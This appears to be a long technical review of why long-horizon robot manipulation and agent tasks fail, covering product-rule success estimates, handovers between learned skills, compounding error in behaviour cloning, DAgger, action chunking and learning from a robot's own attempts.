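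*PhAIL* (2026) applies survival statistics to real robots, but it measures the time until each successful placement rather than the hazard of failure over a plan. To estimate that hazard, researchers would need many trials of the same long task, with a record of the step at which each one failed. Comparing different tasks would confuse the effect of length with differences in difficulty. *SafeManip* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark, found that robots were less safe on longer tasks, but it cautions that this is a property of the tasks it measured and not a law about VLAs.

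### A product-rule test with software agents

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the product rule with the results of 19 language models working as software agents. The agents did jobs in simulated online services using APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. One job was to renew an expired access token and then fetch a current reading. Each full-length service had a storyline of 20 segments, which the researchers tested as separate tasks and in chains.

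GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks. For a chain of twenty tasks, the product rule gives 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, but the model passed 72.7% of these chains. The chains came from only eleven simulated services, so the 90% confidence interval is wide (45.5% to 90.9%), but even its lower end is above 35%.

Part of such a gap could come from averaging over services of different difficulty. To guard against this, Wan and colleagues multiplied the segment rates separately for each model and service before averaging the results. They used nine services, leaving out two in which no model passed many of the chains. This gave a predicted rate of 41.4% for twenty segments. Raising the average separate-task rate of all 19 models, 92.9%, to the twentieth power gives 23%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same services, but they differ in the direction expected from Jensen's inequality. The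 observed rate was 74.4%, higher than both.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap, one of which is an artefact of the grading. A chain's grade depends on its final segment and the earlier results which that segment needs, so an agent can skip some of the work that the separate tasks require. Successful runs of twenty segments on the nine services used a median of only 14 calls. This violates the premise that every step is necessary. If only six segments had counted, independent failures at GPT-5.5's separate-task rate would have produced a pass rate of about 73%.

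Their other explanation is that competence is correlated within a run, so an agent that handles a service's early segments tends to handle the later ones too, and failures cluster in particular places. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on the nine services, the agent put the system into the correct final state but gave an answer that didn't pass, and 167 of those runs came from two services. This clustering is hard to reconcile with an equal, independent chance of failure at every segment. But we can't tell from the pass rates how much of the gap is due to correlation and how much to grading. Wan and colleagues also go a little far when they conclude that length doesn't reduce success multiplicatively, because conditional success rates still multiply. The experiment shows only that the separate-task rates were poor substitutes for them.

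The warning about averages applies equally to robots, but the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over. A robot has fewer ways to skip work, since a cup won't reach the table unless something moves it. The software agents also received truthful error messages that hinted at how to fix each problem, which a robot doesn't get after a missed grasp. Physical plans can even succeed less often than the product rule predicts, as happened with *LADDER*'s timed switching.

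## Handover from one skill to the next

A robot's plan can succeed less often than separate tests of its skills would suggest, because each skill has to start from the state in which the previous one ended. That state includes the robot's pose, the position of every object and the cameras' view. The transition from one skill to the next is called the handover.

### Start sets and end sets

A skill's start set contains the states from which it can begin and reach its goal. Its end set contains the states in which it stops after reaching that goal. A handover works if the first skill stops in a state within the second skill's start set. Researchers call joining skills in this way skill chaining. Nouri and colleagues trace it to George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, who in 2009 trained each new skill to end where the next could begin.

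Suppose a robot has to open a cupboard and grasp a cup inside, and its door-opening skill succeeds when the door is at least 60 degrees open. The robot can meet this goal while standing too far to one side, with its hand still on the handle and the door between its arm and the shelf. If its grasping skill was trained only on starts directly in front of an open cupboard, with an empty hand, it can't start from this position. The door-opening skill still counts as successful because its goal covers only the door's angle.

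The start set of a trained policy has no sharp edge. It is more accurate to give each state s a number f(s), the chance that the skill succeeds from there. A skill's isolated success rate is the average of f over the start states that the testers chose. Its chained success rate is the average of f over the states that the earlier steps leave behind when they succeed, which is the same thing as its conditional step success. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, use the difference as a diagnostic:

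gap = isolated success − chained success

Suppose the grasp works 95% of the time when the robot stands in front of the shelf and 20% of the time when it stands to one side. Testers who always start the robot in front will measure 95%. If the door-opening skill, when it succeeds, leaves the robot in front 70% of the time and to one side 30% of the time, the grasp's chained rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or 72.5%, which is 22.5 percentage points lower than the testers measured. Perfecting the grasp from the front would add only 3.5 points to the chained rate, while teaching the robot to always finish opening the door in front of the shelf would add 22.5.

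The gap can also be negative. In the example of easy and hard homes, it was negative late in the plan because most of the surviving trials were in easy homes. An effect like this can hide a loss at the handover, so both rates should be measured in the same scenes.

To measure isolated success, researchers usually restore a simulator to a saved state. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Skill*, did this for 235,492 skill instances from BEHAVIOR-1K tasks. They replayed a person's demonstration up to the start of each skill and saved the complete state, including anything in the gripper. A policy then starts from that state and has twice as long as the person took to complete the skill. The test measures how a policy performs after a person has carried out all the earlier steps, and that person may have left the scene tidier than the robot would.

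### Ten household tasks

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026), Rui, Zuo and colleagues tested the same skills in isolation and in full tasks. They trained versions of π0.5 on BEHAVIOR-1K demonstrations to perform skills such as moving to an object, picking it up, putting it down and opening a door. In the isolated tests, each skill started from a snapshot of a demonstration. In the full tasks, a planning program called the skills one after another, each starting where the last had stopped. About every seven seconds of simulated time, a model judged from images whether the current skill had worked, and the program could then move on, retry or change the plan.

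In isolated trials, picking up an object worked in 28 of 29 attempts, moving to an object in 27 of 35, placing one inside a container in 11 of 13, placing one on a surface in all 6, and opening a door in all 7. The paper emphasises these success rates, which range from 77% to 100%. Closing a door worked in 4 of 6 attempts, which is below that range.

The robot did much worse on the full tasks, completing an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan over ten tasks with three trials each. It completed half the plan for turning on a radio and 46% of the plan for making microwave popcorn, but none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs. In the round that the paper analyses in detail, the robot completed one of the ten tasks, turning on the radio.

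A skill's success rate and a task's average progress aren't directly comparable, however, because progress falls as plans get longer even if handovers cause no failures. In isolated trials, the seven skills together succeeded 90 times out of 104, or 87%. If the robot kept that rate at every step and stopped at its first failure, the formula for the average number of completed steps would predict average progress of about 45% on these ten tasks, whose reference plans have 4 to 26 steps. A success rate of about 68% per step would give the observed 19.5%. Comparing 87% with 68% is fairer, though still rough, because the tasks use the skills in different proportions. The difference may also understate the problem, because the robot could retry in the full tasks.

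The success criteria also differ. In the isolated tests, the image-reading model judged each trial and people reviewed its decisions. One person scored progress from the videos and gave no credit for valid plans that departed from the reference, so the scores may leave out some work that the robot did in another way. The simulator's own conditions determined full-task success.

Rui and colleagues also sorted 130 failed attempts from one round by cause. In 58 of them, the robot reached the object but the grasp, press or placement failed. In 37, the target was out of view or the robot chose the wrong one, and in 35 the robot stopped too far away to reach it. The researchers attribute all three kinds of failure to the handover because the same policies work when started from snapshots. That is plausible, but a stuck robot fails repeatedly in the same place, so a few bad handovers could account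 for many of the 130 failures. A better test would reset the robot to a clean state at every handover of a full trial and measure how far it gets, but the researchers' software couldn't restore states during a full task.

### Three skills with little loss

Nouri and colleagues found almost no gap in November 2026. After training their simulated arm to reach for a cube, they ran the finished skill 500 times and saved the simulator's complete state at each success. They then trained the grasping skill from start states drawn at random from this pool, and the lifting skill from the end states of grasping.

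The researchers repeated the training process 15 times and tested each resulting set of skills on the same 30 cube positions, for 450 trials in total. Of these, 20 failed at reaching, 38 at grasping and 6 at lifting. The conditional rates given earlier multiply to 0.858, which must equal the overall success rate because both are calculated from the same trials.

The standalone rates of 0.978, 0.940 and 0.987 are more informative. They multiply to 0.907, about five percentage points above the observed rate. Even this small shortfall may have little to do with handovers. Reaching is the first skill, so no handover precedes it, yet its rate was 0.022 lower in the chain than alone, almost as large a difference as the 0.028 for grasping. One possible cause is that training stopped once a skill had scored at least 95% in three evaluations in a row, a rule that favours lucky scores.

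The researchers also extended the chain by keeping the grasping and lifting skills frozen and training a new skill, placing the cube on another cube, from the states in which lifting ended. The robot completed the lift in 385 of 450 trials and the placement in 322 of those, for an overall success rate of 71.6%.

Training on the predecessor's end states is the most obvious difference between the two experiments, and probably an important one, but the tasks also differ in nearly every other way. Nouri's arm was fixed in place and handled one cube, and the simulator gave the policies its exact position. Rui's robot moved through a house, relied on camera images and had to find each object again after turning or opening a door. Nouri's skills handed over when the simulator confirmed success, while Rui's relied on a model's estimate of success. Neither team trained the same skills with and without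 their predecessors' end states, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference in results comes from that training.

Nouri and colleagues compared their chain with a single policy trained on the whole task, which has no handovers. The single policy succeeded more often on average, at 91.4%, but one of its 15 training runs produced a policy that never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded 67% of the time. A single policy also has difficulty with unfamiliar states, because its small errors can grow as it runs.

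### What the last skill leaves behind

A skill can leave the robot in a good position for the next skill but change the scene in a way that makes that skill fail. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw this with Recursia, a system in which a coding agent repairs the programs that a robot uses for its skills and handovers. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate and then move a pudding. The mug was on the plate at the end of all ten trials, but the full task succeeded only once. In a failed trial that the paper examines, the robot's vision software reported that it couldn't find the pudding.

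These counts give the second part of the task a conditional success rate of one in ten. Calculating a gap would also require the pudding skill's success rate from a clean start, because that skill may be poor even without a handover. In another task, a repair raised the success rate for turning on a stove from none of ten trials to all ten, but the robot still never completed the task that combined the stove with moving a pan. In the trials the researchers inspected, the stove came on but the gripper lost the pan. They treat this as a weakness in handling the pan, and the mug and pudding case as a true handover failure.

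*BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested changed scenes more systematically. In one of its examples, a robot that has learned to move an empty bowl to a cabinet finds a potato in the bowl. The move is still possible, but the images no longer look like those in training. The researchers ran four policies on 44 simulated single-skill tasks, each in its original scene and in a version with one change. Depending on the policy, success was lower in the changed version for 50% to 68% of the tasks, and in those tasks it fell by an average of 34% to 67% of its original value.

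Those averages exaggerate the overall effect because they leave out every task on which the policy did equally well or better. Even if the changes had no effect, chance would lower scores on up to about half the tasks. Scenes with two or three changes provide stronger evidence because losses there were both more common and larger, as one would expect if the changes were responsible.

Yang and colleagues also ran ten chains of three skills, moving the arm back to a neutral pose after each skill. Most chains had success rates far below the product of the individual skills' success rates in unchanged scenes. They call this product an upper bound, but a chain can exceed it when failures are correlated.

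Displaced objects might cause failures because they change how the scene looks or because they are in the way. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* tests these explanations separately. With the arm returned to its starting pose, π0.5 succeeded at 82.8% of 640 handovers. When the researchers replayed the same handovers with the displaced objects hidden from the cameras but still physically present, success rose by only 1.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Putting the objects back in their original places raised success to 92.8% and reduced the share of trials with a collision from 17.8% to 2.0%.

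In one pair of skills, the robot opened a drawer and then had to push a plate. Its arm hit the open drawer in all ten trials, whether or not the cameras could see the drawer. The policy seems to repeat the path that worked in training. The open drawer ruined five of the nine skills that could come next, but three others still succeeded at least nine times in ten because their paths passed clear of it. The states from which a skill can succeed therefore depend on how its policy moves as well as on the task.

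Appearance may matter more for the policies in *BOSS*, most of which learned from far less data than π0.5. But the changes in *BOSS* include open drawers and extra objects, so collisions could also cause some of the losses. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* gave a planning model tools to detect and clear obstacles for one of the older policies in *BOSS*, and the share of chains completed rose from 25.7% to 60.0% over 35 starting states.

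### Making the ends and starts meet

Yang and colleagues generated 1,727 changed scenes and expanded their 2,000 demonstrations to 57,000, but training on this more varied data improved only one of the four policies on the changed tasks. Two got worse and one stayed the same. These results may be partly due to how they made the new demonstrations. They replayed the original motions in the changed scenes and discarded the replays that failed, so the policies never saw an arm take a different path around an obstacle.

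Training each skill from its predecessor's end states, as Nouri and colleagues did, widens the start set where needed, but the required width can grow along the chain. If each skill can leave an object up to one centimetre further from its expected place, the eleventh skill must handle errors of up to ten centimetres. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) therefore also adjusts the earlier skill. A second network learns to distinguish the states in which that skill ends from those in which the next one can start, and the earlier skill earns a reward for ending in states that the network can't distinguish from those start states. This method worked on simulated furniture assembly tasks on which previous skill-chaining methods had failed.

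Another approach leaves the skills as they are and adds a movement between them. *SkillWeave* (2026) compares the robot's wrist, arm and hand positions with those at the start of the next skill's demonstrations, and keeps adjusting the robot until the difference is small enough. Engineers can also train a short policy to bridge the two skills. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a policy gets little feedback, because its performance can be judged only when the next skill earns a reward.

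Moving the robot doesn't help if the problem is in the scene, and restoring the scene may undo the work. Yang and colleagues point out that a bridging policy would have to take the potato out of the bowl again to return the bowl to its familiar appearance. An open drawer is easier to deal with if the robot no longer needs it open.

A robot can also check whether it is ready before it starts the next skill. Rui and colleagues propose counting a skill as finished only when its own goal is met and the next skill can begin. For example, the robot should see an object and be able to reach it before picking it up, and it should be holding the object and have the container's opening within reach before placing the object inside. They tested one such rule, which required the target of a navigation step to be within arm's reach. The number of tasks solved rose from none to one in ten, while navigation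 attempts rose from 74 to 99. The check could stop a bad handover, but the robot often had no way to reach a better state.

*Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) states its readiness conditions in words and repairs what the previous skill disturbed, such as a gripper left rotated after opening a door. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* uses geometry instead. The researchers ran each skill alone and recorded the space that the arm, gripper and any carried object passed through in successful trials. Before the robot starts a skill, a program checks whether anything displaced by earlier skills occupies that space. Ten skills need ten sets of recordings, whereas testing every ordered pair of different skills would need ninety.

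The geometric check distinguished bad handovers from good ones better than general image-based models did. Given one failed and one successful handover chosen at random, it rated the failed one riskier 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the best of those models. The general model flagged nearly every skill after an open drawer because it had no information about the path the policy would take.

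Detecting the obstacle was useful only because the robot could then remove it. When the researchers told π0.5 to close the drawer, it succeeded once in 280 attempts, while a short hand-written program succeeded 98.6% of the time. On 128 simulated chains of three or four steps, the complete system raised success from 29.7% to 93.8%. Part of that gain came from choosing a better order for the steps, because the baseline performed them in random order. The researchers have not yet tested the system on a physical robot, where depth cameras and calibration are less reliable.

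### When the easiest grasp ruins the placement

A robot can avoid some bad handovers by performing the earlier skill differently. For example, a robot that has to put a cup under the spout of a coffee machine can grasp the cup by the rim from above or by the body from the side. Grasping the rim is easier, but the robot's hand will then usually hit the spout.

| Grasp | Grasp succeeds | Placement succeeds after this grasp | Both succeed |
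|---|---|---|---|
| From above, by the rim | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| From the side, by the body | 85% | 95% | 81% |

A robot that chooses the best grasp without considering the placement succeeds 19% of the time. It would succeed more often with a grasp that suits the placement, even if that grasp failed ten percentage points more often. Testing each skill separately could miss this problem. If the placement tests always start with the cup held from the side, an engineer will measure 95% success for each skill and expect the pair to succeed 90% of the time.

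Christopher Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, turns this choice into an optimisation problem. Each skill has adjustable settings a, such as the position and angle of a grasp. A learned function Q(s, a) estimates the chance that the skill succeeds from state s with those settings, and a second learned model predicts the state that will follow. For a given sequence of H skills, the planner looks for the settings that maximise

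J = E[Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × ... × Q_H(s_H, a_H)]

where E denotes the average over the predicted states. This has the same form as the product rule, but each skill's success now depends on the state it receives. The factors can be multiplied if the state contains everything about the earlier skills that affects the later ones. The way the robot holds the cup is part of the state, so a bad grasp lowers the estimate for the placement.

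The product of the skills' success probabilities is a better objective than their sum. If nine skills in a plan are certain to succeed and one is certain to fail, the probabilities sum to 9, the same as for a plan of ten skills at 0.9 each. The first plan never works, while the second works about 35% of the time.

To find good settings, the planner samples many candidates near those that each skill would choose for itself, predicts the resulting states and multiplies the estimates. It keeps the best candidates, samples around them and repeats. In one of the dissertation's tasks, a robot needs an L-shaped hook to pull in a block beyond its reach. A robot that considers only the grasp picks up the hook in a way that leaves it too short to reach the block, whereas the planner chooses a grasp that makes the pull possible.

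Agia tested the method on nine simulated tasks of four to ten skills, using 100 arrangements of the objects for each task. On six of the tasks, it matched or beat a method trained directly on the task, although its skills had never been trained on any of the sequences. On the simplest tasks, however, executing each skill without considering the later ones also worked well. Planning ahead matters most when an early choice limits what the robot can do later.

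The method depends on its estimates, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. Suppose the robot has never practised placing a cup held by the rim and wrongly estimates a 90% chance of success. The estimated chance of success for the whole plan is then 86% with the rim grasp and 81% with the side grasp, so the planner chooses the rim grasp, which really works 19% of the time. A search for the highest product tends to select such overestimates. Agia's remedy is to discard the candidates with the most uncertain estimates. This helped greatly in a packing problem that included objects in unfamiliar positions, but slightly reduced success in a hook problem where the planner had reached 97% without it.

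In *ManiSkillFormer*, Yu, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to specify where and from which direction a physical two-armed robot should grasp an object. When the model planned the grasp together with the skills that followed, it specified a grasp on the sides of a cup before pouring, because a grasp on the rim would make the robot collide with itself as it tilted the cup. Pouring succeeded in 14 of 17 trials, compared with 10 of 17 when the model planned each skill separately. An eleven-step task that included pouring succeeded in 5 of 10 trials when the skills were planned together and 1 of 10 when they were planned separately.

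With so few trials, either difference could be due to chance. But the pattern fits the explanation, since planning the skills together did not change the success rate on two long tasks in which the grasp hardly constrained the later steps. Both versions succeeded in 6 of 10 trials at moving six objects and in 8 of 10 at stacking cones.

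## How small errors grow inside a learned skill

A robot can drift into unfamiliar states during a skill as well as at a handover. Suppose a gripper reaching for a cup is two millimetres too far to the left. Its wrist camera image now differs slightly from the training images, so the next motion is slightly worse, and the one after that may be worse again. *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) gives this as the reason why robots trained on demonstrations easily succeed half the time but rarely every time.

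Inside a learned skill, one error makes the next more likely or larger, which researchers call compounding error. A policy that can recover from a slightly wrong state can therefore stop errors from growing, even if it makes small errors just as often. Researchers often also use "compounding" for the multiplication of step success rates, which lowers overall success because there are many chances to fail, even if no error causes another.

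### Copying demonstrations

Most robot policies start with behaviour cloning, which trains them to copy demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the observation and the person's command at each control step. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded command. This method treats each recorded step as a separate example. But once the policy controls the robot, its actions affect what it observes next, so it can reach situations that differ from those in the demonstrations. This difference is called distribution shift.

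In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this can harm performance. In their analysis, a trial lasts T control steps, and the robot receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, for example 1 whenever it is off course. The probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, is ε.

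Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that a first mistake happens at some point is therefore at most the sum of the chances at the T control steps, which is Tε. After that mistake, the training error no longer limits how badly the policy behaves. In the worst case, it pays the full cost at every remaining control step, of which there are at most T. This gives

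extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

A ten-second skill with 50 commands a second has T = 500 control steps. If a policy errs once in 10,000 steps and recovers from every mistake immediately, it spends an average of 0.05 steps off course per trial. The bound is 25 steps. If the policy never recovers and mistakes are equally likely throughout the trial, the average is about 12.5, because a typical first mistake comes halfway through.

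The square applies to the time spent off course, not to the share of trials with a mistake. In this example, about 5% of trials contain a mistake, as the product rule also predicts for 500 control steps that each succeed with probability 0.9999. So even in the worst case for discrete actions, the chance of leaving the expert's path grows at most linearly with T.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do have this quadratic growth. It cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose the correct sequence alternates between 0 and 1, and the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, one error makes every later prediction wrong until another error corrects them.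 The paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

### Corrections in the states the learner reaches

If demonstrations contain no examples of recovery, one remedy is to collect some. Ross and colleagues did this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They train a policy on the expert's demonstrations, run it, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each. They then add these answers to the original data, train a new policy on the combined set, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best on a validation test.

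The improvement depends on how much one mistake costs if the expert then takes over. Call the largest such cost u. Imagine a trial in which the learner controls the first few control steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more control step adds at most u times the chance that it errs there. Starting with the expert in full control and transferring all T control steps in this way gives

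extra cost ≤ uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. If the expert can always recover within ten control steps, so that u is 10, the previous example's bound falls from 25 to 0.5. That comparison assumes the same ε, although a policy may find it harder to be accurate over the wider range of states. And if a mistake breaks a glass, even the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the square returns.

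Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on its play got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. A robot trained only on clean grasps could have the same trouble with a cup that has tipped against its finger.

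### When actions are continuous

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts mismatched actions, which suits a game with a few buttons. But a joint angle can take any value in a range, and a network almost never outputs exactly the value the expert chose. Nearly every action then counts as a mismatch, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. For robots, it makes more sense to measure how far the policy's path is from the expert's.

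In the simplest model, the deviation e changes by a constant factor a at each control step, and the policy adds a fresh error δ:

eₜ₊₁ = a × eₜ + δ

Suppose δ is 0.1 millimetres. If a = 0.9, the deviation levels off at 1 millimetre. After 100 control steps, it reaches 10 millimetres if a = 1 and 260 millimetres if a = 1.05. Whether a is above or below 1 matters much more than the size of each fresh error.

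Control engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor, such as 0.9, at each step. A system is open-loop stable if this happens under a fixed sequence of commands, and closed-loop stable if it happens when a controller reacts to the current state. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that behaviour cloning isn't always safe, even when the robot is open-loop stable and the expert keeps it closed-loop stable. The error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of control steps.

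The reason is that the learned policy has its own reactions to deviations, and these can make a stable system unstable. Imagine a vehicle whose steering might be wired either way. Its sideways deviation x halves at each control step if nobody steers, and a steering command u either adds to it or subtracts from it:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ or xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ − uₜ

An expert who knows that the first equation applies can steer with u = −0.8x, which turns a deviation of x into −0.3x at each control step, so the deviation soon disappears. Under the second equation, the same steering turns x into 1.3x, and a deviation of one millimetre grows to 19 centimetres in 20 steps. If the demonstrations always stay on the line x = 0, the learner can't tell from them which equation is true.

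The learner could avoid the danger here by not steering at all, but Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of systems in which a policy that doesn't react would copy the demonstrations badly. Whatever policy the learner chooses, it destabilises one of the two systems. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

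The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy that uses just the current state and has no randomness that depends on that state. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that errors grow exponentially on a typical robot arm. Plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can avoid it in the worst case.

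### Executing several actions at a time

One way around the theorem is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several future actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before using a new observation. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of 20 actions takes one second. Nearly all leading robot policies do something similar, although moving for a second without using a new observation might seem likely to make errors worse.

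*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of stability. While a chunk runs, the policy can't react badly to its own deviations, and an open-loop stable system reduces them by itself. Suppose a bad reaction at the start of each chunk multiplies the deviation by eight, and each control step then halves it. The deviation doubles over a chunk of two control steps, stays the same over three, and halves over four. The chunk length needed to stop deviations from growing increases only with the logarithm of the bad reaction's strength, so a reaction a thousand times as strong needs about ten more control steps.

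Zhang and colleagues proved that, for long enough chunks, the total squared error along the path is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task. The proof requires an open-loop stable system and a policy that would be stable in its own implicit model of the robot. Many robot arms meet the first condition because a low-level controller drives the hand towards each commanded position, so small differences in its starting position fade. The objects the arm handles are less likely to meet it, since a cup that has begun to tip won't right itself.

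The experiments fit this account. Executing longer chunks greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task, even when all the policies had learned to predict equally far ahead. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks open-loop stability, chunking greatly reduced performance.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead change the demonstrations. They add random noise to the expert's actions, record the actions the expert intended, and mix these runs with undisturbed ones. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Under smoothness assumptions, the error grows by at most a factor proportional to T. In simulation, the method worked about as well as DAgger without repeatedly querying the expert. But contact between a gripper and a cup is abrupt, so the smoothness assumption is doubtful for grasping. The researchers also warn that such noise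 may be undesirable on highly dexterous robots.

### Old observations work as well as chunks

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested three common explanations for the success of chunking. The first is that chunks reproduce the smooth, connected motions of human demonstrators. The second is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to compound its errors. The third is that learning to predict many actions gives the network a better internal representation of the scene.

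The main comparison used a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every control step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Unlike chunking, a delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions. If either difference were essential to how well chunking works, the delayed policy should do worse.

It did better on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The table gives success rates for Libero-90 and for three tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. In the last column, the policy picks a random delay for each action.

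| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

Human pauses partly explain why old observations help. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators often paused at the handle before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't determine how long the pause has lasted, and it predicts some mixture of waiting and pulling. An image from before the pause better indicates when to pull. Across Libero-90, the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten control steps (about half a second) earlier.

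But pauses can't be the whole explanation. On several tasks, the current image predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as an older one did, and chunking still raised success considerably. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to slower compounding of errors. They assume that the deviation after a control step is at most the deviation before it plus the error in the action. They also assume that the action is wrong by at most the deviation in the observed state plus ε, which is now a distance instead of a probability. A policy that uses the current state then satisfies

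eₜ₊₁ ≤ eₜ + (eₜ + ε) = 2eₜ + ε

so the deviation can double at every control step. After H control steps it can be on the order of 2^H × ε, and the paper proves that some systems reach this.

With chunks of k actions, every action in a chunk depends on the deviation e at the start of the chunk. Each action adds at most e + ε, so the deviation at the end is at most e + k(e + ε), or (k + 1)e + kε. The deviation can grow by a factor of about k + 1 per chunk, so over H/k chunks it can reach roughly (k + 1)^(H/k) × ε. For H = 100, raising k from 1 to 20 reduces the growth factor from 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, to 21⁵, about 4.1 million. A delayed policy has the same bound because its observations also come from before the latest errors.

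Both numbers are too large to be realistic predictions for a robot. Even the smaller one would turn an error of a thousandth of a millimetre into a deviation of four metres. The bounds are so large because they assume no natural stability and allow for a policy whose reactions make every deviation worse. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that deviations fade. For an arm that goes almost exactly to each commanded position, Lazzati and colleagues give factors on the order of H² and H²/k. With the same values, these are 10,000 and 500, so the bound is 20 times smaller when the robot looks less often or uses older images.

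A fixed delay did worse than chunking on Robomimic, however. Lazzati and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble, a group of predictors that often do better combined than any one of them does alone. The policy learns to predict each action separately from the current observation and from each of the k − 1 observations before it. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictions, while a chunk uses each in turn. Picking the delay at random also uses them all, and this recovered most of the lost performance on Tool Hang and Transport but only about a third on Square.

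The same pattern appeared on a real Franka arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup, with 50 trials per method on each task. Policies with fixed delays beat the policy that used the latest observation but didn't always match chunking. Policies with random delays matched or beat chunking.

Averaging the predictions from different delays, a usual way to combine an ensemble, brought them closer to the demonstrators' actions. But on Tool Hang the averaged policy succeeded only 42.2% of the time, less often than a policy with a single fixed delay, which is hard to reconcile with the ensemble explanation. Something about switching between predictions seems to matter as well. The evidence for ensembles in general is stronger, since combining separately trained policies raised success on Transport from 12.6% with ordinary chunking to 41.5%.

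The findings also depend on the robot's command rate. Most of the experiments used 15 to 20 commands a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking unless they executed actions in groups of five. A robot that acts on old images also reacts late when something in the scene moves.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Chunks and delays slow the growth of errors but don't teach the policy what to do after an error. A robot's own attempts include the states where it goes wrong, but copying every attempt would teach it to repeat its mistakes. Either a person has to supply better actions for those states, or the training method has to identify which of the robot's actions were good.

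*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a Physical Intelligence method in which people watch some of the robot's attempts and take over when it errs. This approach derives from DAgger, but the person steers the robot out of trouble instead of labelling each state afterwards. Such corrections fix large mistakes, but people don't always intervene at the right moment, and their interruptions do little to make the robot faster.

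For everything else, the method trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate how many control steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as very long ones. Suppose the estimate is 300 steps, and 50 steps later it has fallen to 200. The robot has gained 50 steps on the original estimate. If the estimate has instead risen to 400, the robot has lost 150. This gain or loss is called the advantage of the actions taken in between.

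The advantage helps locate mistakes whose effects appear only later. A robot making espresso may struggle to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, because it gripped the basket at the wrong angle. If the value function detects the bad grip, its estimate worsens at the grasp, before the insertion fails. Recap labels an action "good" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise, but it always labels human corrections "good". The policy trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When the robot works, the software always sets the label to "good".

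Amin and colleagues report that this training cut the failure rate by about half and more than doubled successes per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The paper's text doesn't give exact rates before and after training. If espresso failures fell by half and the success rate ended at 90% or higher, it must have started at roughly 80% or more. According to the company's web page, however, espresso success more than doubled, which would mean that it started below 50% and that failures fell more than fivefold. The two accounts can't both be right, but even the smaller gain would be useful. If a robot had to make five drinks in a row, raising its success rate per drink from 80% to 90% would raise its chance of completing all five from 33% to 59%.

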